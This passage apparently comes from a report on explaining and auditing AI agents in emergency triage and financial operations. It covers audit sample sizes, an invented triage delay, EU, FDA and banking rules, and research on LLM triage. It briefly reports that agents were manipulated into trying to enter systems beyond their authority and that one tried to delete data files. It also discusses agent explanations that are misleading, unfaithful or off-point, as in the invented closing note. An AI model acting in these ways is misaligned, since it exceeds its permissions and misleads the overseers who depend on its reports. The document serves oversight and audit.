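gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, or about 33%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37% on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from health and business data. The 25% pass mark suggested earlier is near the middle of that range.

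Explanations can improve predictions on average but make some worse. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. For most of the larger models, the figure was 6% to 8%. A company should therefore check the cases that most readers got wrong as well as the average.

To test the supplier explanation, the company could show clerks a new case:

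> A supplier asks to change its bank account. The agent's memory contains a call-back note that is two months older than the request. Will the agent change the account, or stop and ask for a call?

One group of clerks reads that the agent changed the account "because it had found a note of a call-back". Another reads that it "accepted a call-back note from March for a change requested in November, without checking the date". A third gets no explanation. The company then runs the agent on the same case several times to find out what it usually does. If it usually changes the account, the longer explanation should help clerks predict this, while the shorter one might lead them to expect a proper check.

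Testing separate groups is better than testing the same people twice, because people may improve on a second attempt simply by thinking longer. If 60% of predictions are right without an explanation and 80% with one, the company needs about 80 predictions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also use many different cases, since one unusual case could decide the result.

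A false explanation can still lead people to correct predictions. Suppose the company tells clerks that the agent trusts long-standing suppliers, but its decisions actually depend on old call-back notes. If the long-standing suppliers are also the ones with old notes, clerks who believe the explanation will usually predict correctly. The reader check therefore cannot replace an intervention test.

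Prediction is also the wrong test for some readers. It suits the clerk who supervises the agent and the manager who approves its actions, but the supplier's owner doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. A better test for her is whether, after reading the explanation, she can say what went wrong and what she should do about it.

### How many explanations to check

No organisation can check every explanation by hand, so it has to draw conclusions from a sample. If 2% of explanations are false, the chance that 150 randomly chosen ones include at least one false one is

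1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If about 2% of explanations are false, a sample of 150 would contain only about three false ones, which is enough to discover that the problem exists but far too few to measure how common it is.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean result means. If reviewers check 300 explanations and find no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

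(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen explanations and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all explanations are false. When there are no errors, a common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of checks. If reviewers find one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

If a company requires 300 checks without an error, a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, even though that rate is well below 1%. The company could instead check about 475 explanations and allow one error, which would equally support the conclusion that the error rate is below 1%.

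These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every false explanation. If a reviewer caught only one in six, as the automated judge described earlier did with bad summaries, and 2% of explanations were false, 150 checks would have only a 39% chance of revealing any. Even if 300 checks found none, about 6% of explanations could still be false. An organisation can estimate its own reviewer's detection rate by planting known false explanations in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

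They also assume that errors are independent. Because errors cluster within runs, 300 explanations from ten runs provide much less evidence than 300 from different runs, so it is safer to draw one from each run.

A sample of all runs may also contain very few of the actions that matter most. If one run in a hundred changes a supplier's bank details, a random sample of 300 runs will include about three such changes, too few to judge how well the agent explains them. The company needs a separate sample of 300 runs that change bank details. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours, and the company would have to repeat the work after replacing the model or substantially changing its instructions.

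## Health-care triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, so that a hospital treats the most urgent first rather than in order of arrival. When an agent does the sorting, the worst result is more serious than the lost payment in the supplier run, because a patient can become much sicker while waiting.

Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes it as a standard five-level procedure that lets nurses quickly sort patients by severity and by the resources they will probably need. The levels, simplified, are as follows.

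| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately |
| 2 | Is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Is stable but will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Will probably need one resource |
| 5 | Will probably need none |

Before assigning level 3, the nurse checks the patient's pulse, breathing and blood oxygen. In an adult, a pulse above 100 beats a minute is a reason to consider level 2.

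### Scoring a patient once and managing a queue

A scoring tool takes the patient's complaint and first measurements and returns an urgency level. Most explanation methods assume this kind of single step from input to output. The nurse must still reassess the patient and notice if the score no longer fits.

A triage agent can take over much of that work. It questions the patient, assigns a level, orders tests, changes the level as results arrive, decides who gets the next free room, and may send people home or on to a ward. The timing of its reassessments then matters as much as how it scores patients.

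There is little published evidence of such agents working in hospitals. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in November 2025 for studies of health-care agents with explicit explanation features. They found 1,102 records, of which nine studies qualified. These covered fields such as radiology, psychiatry and drug research, but not emergency triage. None reported prospective use with patients. A review of research papers can miss commercial products, so some hospitals may use triage agents that this one did not find.

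ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how urgently to seek care, but the user decides whether to go to hospital. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million US adults a day seeking health advice. That figure presumably covers ChatGPT as a whole, since Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, describes the first release of the health version as limited to a small group.

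### Forty minutes in a waiting room

Consider an invented case in which an agent manages the queue of an emergency department. A woman of 61 arrives with abdominal pain.

1. At 14:05, the agent questions her and reads a pulse of 84. It expects her to need blood tests and a scan, and ranks her level 3.
2. At 14:50, it rereads the charts of everyone waiting. Nothing in hers has changed.
3. At 15:10, a nurse measures her pulse at 118 and enters it in the chart.
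4. At 15:25, a room becomes free. The agent gives it to a man, also level 3, who arrived after her.
5. At 15:50, the agent rereads the charts, finds the pulse of 118 and raises her to level 2.
6. At 15:55, a doctor sees her and suspects internal bleeding.

The first ranking is easy to explain and justify because her pulse was normal and she needed two resources. The change to level 2 is also correct. But an account of only these two rankings would make the agent look careful and omit the 40 minutes when the chart contained a warning the agent had not read.

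There are several possible reasons for such a delay, and different people would have to answer for them.

| Possible cause | What the record would show | Who has to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads charts only once an hour | Readings at 14:50 and 15:50, and a fixed schedule | Whoever chose and approved the interval |
| The measurement reached the chart late | Different times for measuring and saving | The hospital, or the supplier of its records software |
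| The agent read the new pulse but left her at level 3 | A reading at 15:10 with no change of level | The vendor, and the hospital that approved the agent |
| The software alerted somebody who did not respond | An alert with a named recipient and no answer | The hospital, for its staffing and alert rules |

In this case, the schedule caused the delay. If new measurements arrive at random times, an agent that checks every 60 minutes leaves them unread for 30 minutes on average and for up to an hour, so a 40-minute delay is ordinary. Checking every ten minutes would cut the average to five minutes. Asking the agent for its reasons would not help explain the delay, because a person chose the interval before the patient arrived.

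The record needs to show separately when the nurse measured the pulse, when the measurement reached the chart, when the agent read it and when the agent acted. If the log stored only the time of the last change to the chart, it might seem that the pulse and the new ranking were entered at the same time.

The delay in reading the pulse also differs from the delay in care. If the agent had read the pulse at 15:10 and raised the patient's level, she would probably have had the room at 15:25, half an hour before she actually saw the doctor. To show that the agent would have raised her level, the hospital would have to replay the run with the new pulse available at 15:10, because an agent may read a warning and not act on it.

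### Who went ahead

The free room went to a man who had the same triage level as the woman but had waited less time. Explaining her wait therefore means explaining why the agent put him first.

An agent might order patients within a triage level by asking a language model to compare them two at a time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Can LLMs Rank?*, for emergency patients and for people in need of housing services. The comparisons can contradict one another. If a model puts patient A before B, B before C, and C before A, no ranking can respect all three judgments, so the software has to override one.

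To measure this, the researchers count the circular groups of three, T, and compare them with the largest possible number:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

Five patients form ten groups of three, at most five of which can be circular, so one circular group gives ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A second measure, Kendall's τ, compares the final rankings from two runs. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. If one of the ten pairs is in opposite order, τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

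A hospital needs to measure both how often a model contradicts itself within a run and how stable its rankings are between runs. Of the three models Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama always contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs. They argue that when a model's judgments are inconsistent, a person's place in the ranking depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradictions, which is unfair even if no group does worse on average. Neither measure would detect a bias such as always putting older patients last, because that bias is consistent.

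It would be simpler to order patients within a level by arrival time and require the agent to record a clinical reason for any exception. The man's place at 15:25 would then need a reason that a nurse could check.

### What the patient, the nurse and the incident review need

An explanation is most useful to the patient at 14:05, while she can still act on it, because an appeal next month cannot get her examined any earlier.

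> An automated system has placed you in the third of five urgency groups. Your pulse was normal at 14:05, and you will probably need blood tests and a scan. More urgent patients will go first, even if they arrive later. If the pain gets worse or you feel faint, tell the nurse at the desk at once. The nurse can change your place.

Afterwards, the hospital should tell the patient that a nurse recorded a faster pulse at 15:10, that the system did not read it until 15:50, and that another patient got a room in between. It should also tell her whether the wait harmed her and how to complain. It should not give her the other patient's name or diagnosis, which she does not need.

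The nurse at 15:10 has seconds. Reasons for the original ranking would hardly help, but one line next to the patient's name might have changed what happened next:

> Level 3 was set at 14:05 from a pulse of 84. The pulse of 118 entered at 15:10 has not been used. The next check is at 15:50.

The nurse could then have moved the patient up or called a doctor. Without this line, the nurse could reasonably assume that the agent had received the pulse when it was entered. Ordinary software can produce the line by comparing the times of the last ranking and the last measurement, without a model-generated explanation.

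Incident reviewers have weeks and need much more information: the chart as the agent saw it at each reading, the order of the whole queue at 15:25, and the name of whoever approved the hourly schedule. To judge whether the man should have gone first, they also need access to his measurements, which the woman cannot see. They should then search for other patients whose abnormal readings waited more than, say, ten minutes. If there were 30 last month, the fault is in the hospital's system, and retraining one nurse would not fix it.

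### The EU's rules

Annex III to the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, together with systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The main duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

The date that applies depends on what the system does. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a triage system that is a medical device and meets the conditions of Article 6(1) is high-risk through the Act's rules for regulated products, while one that is not a medical device is high-risk through Annex III. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of the second group, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients "without performing clinical assessment" and a chatbot that judges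 the urgency of mental-health crises. The draft excludes systems that only schedule medical appointments or estimate healing times to help manage beds.

The agent in the invented case questions patients and orders tests, so it is probably a medical device. The product route covers devices that need approval from an independent assessor, roughly Class IIa and above, according to a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026).

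The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III. A triage device fits the wording of that list, but if it counts as high-risk only through the product route, a hospital could argue that Article 86 does not apply. The more clinical work an agent does, the later the duties that apply to it start and the less certain the patient's right to an explanation becomes.

The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but it does not require a clinician to approve every ranking. Article 22(4) of the GDPR comes closer to a rule on autonomous use. It generally forbids solely automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so a hospital that wanted an agent to triage everyone without a human decision would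 probably need such a law.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding FDA guidance document reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption.

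| Condition for exemption | The agent in the invented case |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Two separate pulse readings would probably be acceptable, but a continuous heart monitor would not |
| It displays or analyses medical information | It meets this condition |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | It fails, because it chooses who gets the room |
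| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice | It fails, because the decision is urgent |

The last condition comes closest to a legal test of an explanation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and the data behind it. Clinicians should then be able to rely on their own judgment and not primarily on the software. But the agency considers that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information.

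The FDA's examples show that enforcement can depend on urgency, even if the on-screen explanations are equally good. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can avoid enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can also avoid it, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

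Software that fails a condition is still allowed, but it counts as a device, so the developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. Software that advises patients directly is also a device under the guidance, although the FDA applies other policies to it and does not enforce every requirement against low-risk products.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. This is awkward for triage because whether a decision is time-critical can change while the patient waits. At 14:05, a nurse might have had five minutes to review the reasons for level 3. At 15:10, with the patient's pulse at 118, five minutes would have been too long.

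### Why urgency strains the test

Even when no single patient is urgent, the nurse may be unable to review the queue as fast as the agent changes it. If 30 people are waiting and the nurse spends two minutes on each, reviewing the queue once takes an hour. An agent that updates the order every five minutes will have changed it 12 times by then. Human review has the same capacity problem in payments, but patients cannot wait for the reviewer to catch up.

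Haste also makes people lean more on the software. In FDA's town hall on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials described two results of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them. The second fits the nurse at 15:10, who saw the fast pulse but received no alert. Lack of seniority can make this worse. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is confidently wrong, and a surgeon said a junior doctor might not feel able to question it.

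Clinicians already make urgent decisions on incomplete information, so it would be unreasonable to demand a full review of every ranking. It seems better to let the agent raise a patient's urgency and alert a nurse by itself, but require a clinician to approve any decision to lower a patient's urgency or send them home. These decisions can usually wait a few minutes, and a mistake is harder to reverse once the patient has left. The hospital would still have to watch how often the agent raises patients, because each one who moves up delays others, and raising everybody to level 2 would leave the queue with no order.

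### Whether explanations protect clinicians

The best-known experiment on this question predates current language models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI model is biased. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part, and that 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

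Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound model with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points, but deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by more than that. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, accuracy did not recover even though the explanations made the problem visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

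The study used image-based explanations and written cases, so we cannot infer from it how a nurse would respond to a sentence about a patient in the next room. A sentence is easier to check than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, but it may also be more persuasive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' small study of web agents gives further reason for caution, because a clearer display did not improve accuracy. Until somebody runs such a trial with triage agents, a hospital should not count an explanation as a safeguard against bad advice.

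The nine systems in Collaco and colleagues' review do not fill this gap. All nine gave text explanations, usually step by step, and most linked them to guidelines or research papers. Only two also explained how the system behaves across many cases, which a hospital would need to know to find a fault like the hourly schedule. None clearly set out how a clinician would supervise the agent or step in. Collaco and colleagues also warn that the written reasoning may not be faithful to how the system reached its answer.

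### How well language models triage

Reading the pulse sooner might not have helped the woman. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between nurses and patients. A model generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and clinicians wrote another 50. Each tested model gave an ESI level after the opening exchange about the main complaint, then again at four later points.

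The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The score weights errors by the square of their size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing it with level 2. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record at once. They scored lower at every point in the conversations and did not really improve as they received more of the conversation.

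In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. The best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians each scored at least 0.887. The clinicians generally waited for more evidence before deciding.

When asked, the models could extract danger signs from the later evidence, and they found more in the urgent cases, so they had not simply overlooked it. Yet deleting part of the later conversation hardly changed their rankings, whereas deleting the opening complaint did. In the four models with readable probabilities, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six by the end of the conversation. The triage agent might therefore mention the pulse of 118 in its written account and still leave the patient at level 3.

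The conversations were mostly artificial, and newer models may do better, but turning on the models' extended reasoning did not remove the problem. A hospital can test its own agent by replaying cases with a pulse of 84 and then 118, and counting how often the triage level changes.

Tests of consumer advice are harder to interpret. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested it on 60 written cases in 16 variants each, which produced 960 responses. According to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians set the correct urgency levels, and the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

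epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. DHInsights describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure, for whom the tool advised waiting even after identifying the danger in its explanation.

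The 52% figure is weaker than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from 33 of 64 responses to variants of only four cases. They tested six other models, but not ChatGPT Health itself, on the original versions of those cases. When the original instructions forced the models to choose one of four letters, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, the share rose to 50%, but all the answers counted as not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours".

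In earlier tests on a similar asthma case, three models chose the emergency option in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. A mismatch between an agent's explanation and its advice can therefore come partly from the answer format. Hospitals can't rely on free text alone, because a triage queue needs an urgency level for each patient. But they can have software flag any patient whose written assessment names a danger sign while the assigned level is 3 or less urgent.

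### Validated outcomes or explanations

Some clinicians and researchers think hospitals should worry less about explanations and more about whether the tool improves patients' outcomes. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Jabbour and colleagues' result supports this view, since the explanations in their study did not stop clinicians from following a bad model, and a trial might have kept that model out of the hospital.

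Good evidence about outcomes is hard to get, and written cases are a poor substitute. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a study of the digital-health company Babylon's triage system, found that the system gave safer advice on average than doctors did, but cautioned that results from written cases do not directly show real-world safety. Srirag and colleagues' models performed much better on completed records than when the evidence arrived in stages.

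Trials with real patients must be large because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose late recognition seriously harms one waiting patient in 2,000, and the agent doubles this to one in 1,000. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A department that sees 200 patients a day would take about 15 months to enrol both groups, and the vendor might replace the model before the trial ended.

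Even if a trial showed that the agent shortened the average wait, the woman would still be entitled to ask why nobody acted on her pulse. The hospital could not learn about the hourly schedule from the average wait, so it would not know what to change. A court deciding who should pay for her injury would need to know whether the nurse entered the pulse promptly, who chose the interval, and whether the vendor had warned the hospital about it.

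The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely talking about different explanations. Jabbour and colleagues tested reasons that clinicians read while making a decision, and explanations of that kind need evidence that they help. Appeals, learning and liability depend mainly on an accurate record of what the agent read, when it read it and who went ahead. A hospital should demand outcome evidence before letting an agent manage the queue, and should keep the record even if that evidence is strong.

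## Financial operations

A bank that blocks an account over suspected money laundering often cannot tell the customer why, because most countries forbid banks to reveal that they have reported a suspicion. Only the bank and its supervisor can then check the bank's reasons. Supervisors disagree about how much a bank's AI should have to explain.

### What agents do in finance

In payments, an agent can match invoices, check payees, look into failed transfers, and release or hold money. When monitoring software flags unusual transactions as possible money laundering, an agent collects the customer's records, then closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. In credit, an agent gathers the applicant's documents and credit scores and drafts a decision. Conventional algorithms already place trading orders in fractions of a second, so a trading agent is more likely to read news and choose positions,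 or to sort out trades that fail to settle.

Most AI in finance still seems to be prediction models, not agents. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB reported that banks were making rapid progress with traditional AI in credit risk, fraud detection and internal controls, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing business. Payment companies reported faster and more accurate identity checks.

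Some agents are already in use, however. According to Banking Dive, the US bank BNY is deploying hundreds of "digital employees" across whole workflows, while TD Bank's US arm is still assessing what agents could do. The fraud agent described earlier, which proposes detection rules for staff to approve, is also in use. There is much less public evidence of agents moving customers' money or placing trades on their own. Tests at a large life insurer give one reason for caution. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

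### The gap in US guidance

From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering checks.

The supervisory guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should still determine what controls such systems need. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

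Because of the exclusion, the guidance may cover only part of a money-laundering check. If a statistical model scores the transactions and raises the alert, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that reviews the alert, even though the agent decides whether anyone investigates. If a fixed rule, such as a limit on cash deposits, raises the alert, the guidance covers neither the rule nor the agent, because its definition of a model also excludes simple rules.

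A US bank must still monitor for suspicious activity and report it, operate safely, and give specific reasons to people it refuses credit. It can also choose to apply the guidance's main idea, "effective challenge", to its agents. Effective challenge is critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes. For an agent that handles alerts, these experts would need access to full records of its runs and the power to reopen closed alerts.

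In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would only collect comments, so it would not fill the gap by itself. Any later rules may be light for routine work, because *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter regulation of low-risk AI.

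### The FSB's sound practices

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 voluntary practices. Four cover governance of the whole organisation, and eight cover management of particular systems. The table compares the final guidance, as reported by Reuters and DIGIT, with the June draft.

| Subject | June draft | October final |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Define which actions need approval, such as high-risk ones | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask |
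| Nature of agents | Treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they do not reason like humans |
| Explainability | Choose more explainable AI where feasible, or add other controls | Much the same |
| Documentation, transparency and outside suppliers | Covered | Further considerations added |
| Status | A menu to choose from | Still voluntary |

A manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague may take its stated reasons on trust, but they are only claims to check against the record.

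The FSB's draft distinguished local from global explainability. For an agent, local explainability means tracing the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions behind one outcome. This might show, for example, that an agent closed a pensioner's alert after reading a contract. Global explainability describes the agent's typical paths across many runs, which might show that it closes nearly every pensioner's alert after reading a single document.

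The log suggested in the draft would record the agent's reasoning for each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. This last item is easy to overlook, but without it reviewers may miss an agent that wrongly counts every closed alert as a success, because each closing note may look reasonable on its own.

Months before the draft appeared, UK Finance (2025), the British banks' association, acknowledged that the duties on human oversight and explainability were unclear for agents, but warned against premature guidance. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought the draft too weak, because a menu of options applied by firms with a commercial reason to move fast could validate "whatever an institution was already doing".

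The content on agents became stricter in the final practices, but they are still voluntary, so that objection still applies. The effectiveness of the approval triggers also depends on the firm that sets them. A bank could comply by requiring approval only for payments above a million euros.

### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Canada defines a model more broadly than the United States does. Guideline E-23 on model risk, from the Canadian banking supervisor OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It explicitly includes AI methods and counts a system as a model if it processes data into "results", whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates. An agent that closes alerts produces results, so it probably falls under the guideline. A bank that uses the same agent in Toronto and New York may therefore have to validate it as a model only in Toronto.

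Singapore's central bank, MAS, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that expressly cover AI agents. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The reliance criterion suits agents well because reliance can grow without any change to the software. For example, if investigators stop rereading an agent's closing notes, they are relying on it more, and its rating should rise.

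The UK is mostly keeping its existing rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that leaves unchanged both the rules that make named senior managers accountable and the rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how these rules apply to autonomous AI. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision and from live tests of firms' systems.

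Freshfields (2026), drawing on the same review, notes that AI models may answer similar questions differently, which makes it harder for firms to treat customers consistently, keep clear audit trails and explain outcomes. A bank can measure this by running the agent 20 times on the same alert. If the agent closes the alert 12 times and escalates it eight times, chance is part of the explanation for any one customer's outcome, and a person should probably decide the case.

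### Trading records

Trading has some of the most exact record-keeping rules in finance. EU law requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. High-frequency trading firms must keep records in time order, including cancelled orders and quotes, and set their clocks to within 100 microseconds of standard time. Transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

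Order records show precisely what a firm did, but they begin too late to explain an agent's decision. Suppose an agent reads a two-year-old news story saying that a manufacturer has lost its largest customer, and decides to sell two million euros of the manufacturer's bonds. It passes the instruction to a conventional algorithm, which splits it into 80 well-timed orders. The order records are accurate and identify the agent as the decision-maker, but they do not contain the story or its date.

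The firm can close this gap by attaching the identifier of the agent's run to every resulting order. An investigator could then trace an order back to the story, the position limits and any risk check. The link would also help explain cancelled orders, which can be an ordinary response to new prices or part of an attempt to mislead other traders, since the times and prices may fit either explanation. The run record might show that a new price arrived just before the agent cancelled, though the agent's written reasons alone would not be enough to establish why it cancelled.

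Trading desks work too fast for people to read all this. According to The Asian Banker, some securities regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. Automated judges have rated bad explanations leniently, so a firm should test such a judge on runs with known faults, such as the one with the old news story, before relying on it.

### Three money-laundering alerts

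At a hypothetical bank, an agent reviews alerts and may close them or escalate them to an investigator. It may also block payments from an account for up to 24 hours, after which an employee must confirm or lift the block.

| Reason for the alert | What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A bakery deposits 14,200 euros in cash in a week, twice its usual amount | The town held its summer festival that week, and the bakery deposited 13,600 euros in festival week last year | Closes the alert |
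| A retired teacher sends 55,000 euros abroad to a new payee | A contract in her file shows that she has just sold a house for 180,000 euros | Closes the alert |
| A student receives 18,400 euros from 11 people in four days | He has sent 16,300 euros on to one foreign account, each time within six hours | Escalates the alert and blocks the account, which holds 2,100 euros |

The student's pattern is typical of a money mule, somebody who passes on criminals' money through their own account, sometimes without knowing it. The agent's response looks sensible. The mistake is in the second alert, for which the agent wrote this closing note:

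> Funds come from a documented house sale. Consistent with the customer's circumstances. No suspicion. Closed.

The first sentence correctly explains where the money came from, but the alert was about where it went. The teacher may be buying a holiday flat, or a fraudster may have persuaded her to move her savings to a "safe" account. The agent has no evidence either way, because it never looked into the payee. A reviewer who checked only whether the contract existed would still approve the explanation.

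### Justifying a closed alert

Banks tend to put more work into explaining why an alert was escalated, because an investigator will read the explanation. The decision to close an alert needs at least as much justification, since usually nobody looks at it again. An investigator loses half an hour if the agent wrongly escalates the bakery's alert, but if it wrongly closes the teacher's, the bank may not find out until she reports that her savings are gone.

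Checking a sample of closed alerts gives only limited assurance that the agent closed the rest correctly. If the agent closes 9,500 alerts a month and a random check of 300 finds no mistakes, up to about 95 could still have been wrongly closed.

A good justification for closing the bakery's alert might read:

> The alert was raised because the bakery deposited 14,200 euros in cash in the week of 6 July, against a weekly average of 7,000 euros. The explanation is the town's festival, which ran from 8 to 11 July. The bakery deposited 13,600 euros in festival week last year, and its card sales, reported by the payment processor, also doubled this year. The evidence against this explanation is that deposits were 600 euros higher than last year. Higher prices could account for the difference, but nobody has confirmed this. Checks found no large transfers out of the account and no other alerts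 about the owner. Till receipts were not checked. The alert should be reopened if weekly deposits are still above 10,000 euros in August.

This note addresses the feature that raised the alert, and the card sales come from a source the bakery does not control. It also records what the agent did not check, so a reviewer can disagree with the decision to do without till receipts. Software could have caught the teacher's case by comparing each closing note with the reason for its alert. An alert about a new foreign payee should stay open until the record contains some evidence about that payee.

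In October 2025, US authorities told banks that they need not document a decision against filing a suspicious activity report. This saves human analysts a good deal of writing, but that is a weaker reason for an agent to skip an explanatory note, because software can assemble most of it from the record of the agent's run with little effort. Without the note, nobody can tell whether the case was closed carefully. The EU's new money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires banks to record each assessment of a suspicion, even if it does not lead to a report.

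### What the student may learn

Escalating the student's alert required only grounds for suspicion. Blocking his account needs more justification, because it can leave him unable to buy food. The agent needs authority for the block, evidence that waiting would allow the money to be moved out of reach, and a reason to think that nothing milder would work.

An investigator reviews the case that afternoon and reports it to the national financial-intelligence unit, which collects such reports. From then on, the bank has to be careful about what it tells the student. In the United States, a bank may not disclose a suspicion report or any information that would reveal that one exists. In the UK, bank staff can commit a crime by disclosing a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The purpose is to stop suspects from moving money or destroying evidence. The supervisor can see everything,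 so the bank has to write two accounts of the same block. The student's version might read:

> We have stopped payments out of your account ending in 3056 during a review. Money can still be paid in. An employee will decide by 10:40 tomorrow whether to keep this restriction. If you need money for rent, food or medicine, you can phone the number on your card. You can complain to us or to the financial ombudsman. The law limits what we can say about some reviews, so we may be unable to give you a reason.

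The supervisor's version contains the reasons:

A bank's autonomous agent blocked a customer's account at 10:40 under rule 7, which allows a 24-hour block when money is leaving faster than an investigator can review it. In four days, 11 people with no earlier link to the customer had paid in 18,400 euros, and he had sent 16,300 euros to one foreign account, each time within six hours of being paid. The evidence against the block was that he had told the bank in March that he sells used bicycles, and two of the payments mentioned a bicycle. The agent did not question him first because the remaining 2,100 euros could have left and the question could have revealed the suspicion. An investigator confirmed the block at 14:10, filed a report at 16:30 and released 640 euros for rent. Employees lifted 31 of the agent's last 100 blocks at the first review.

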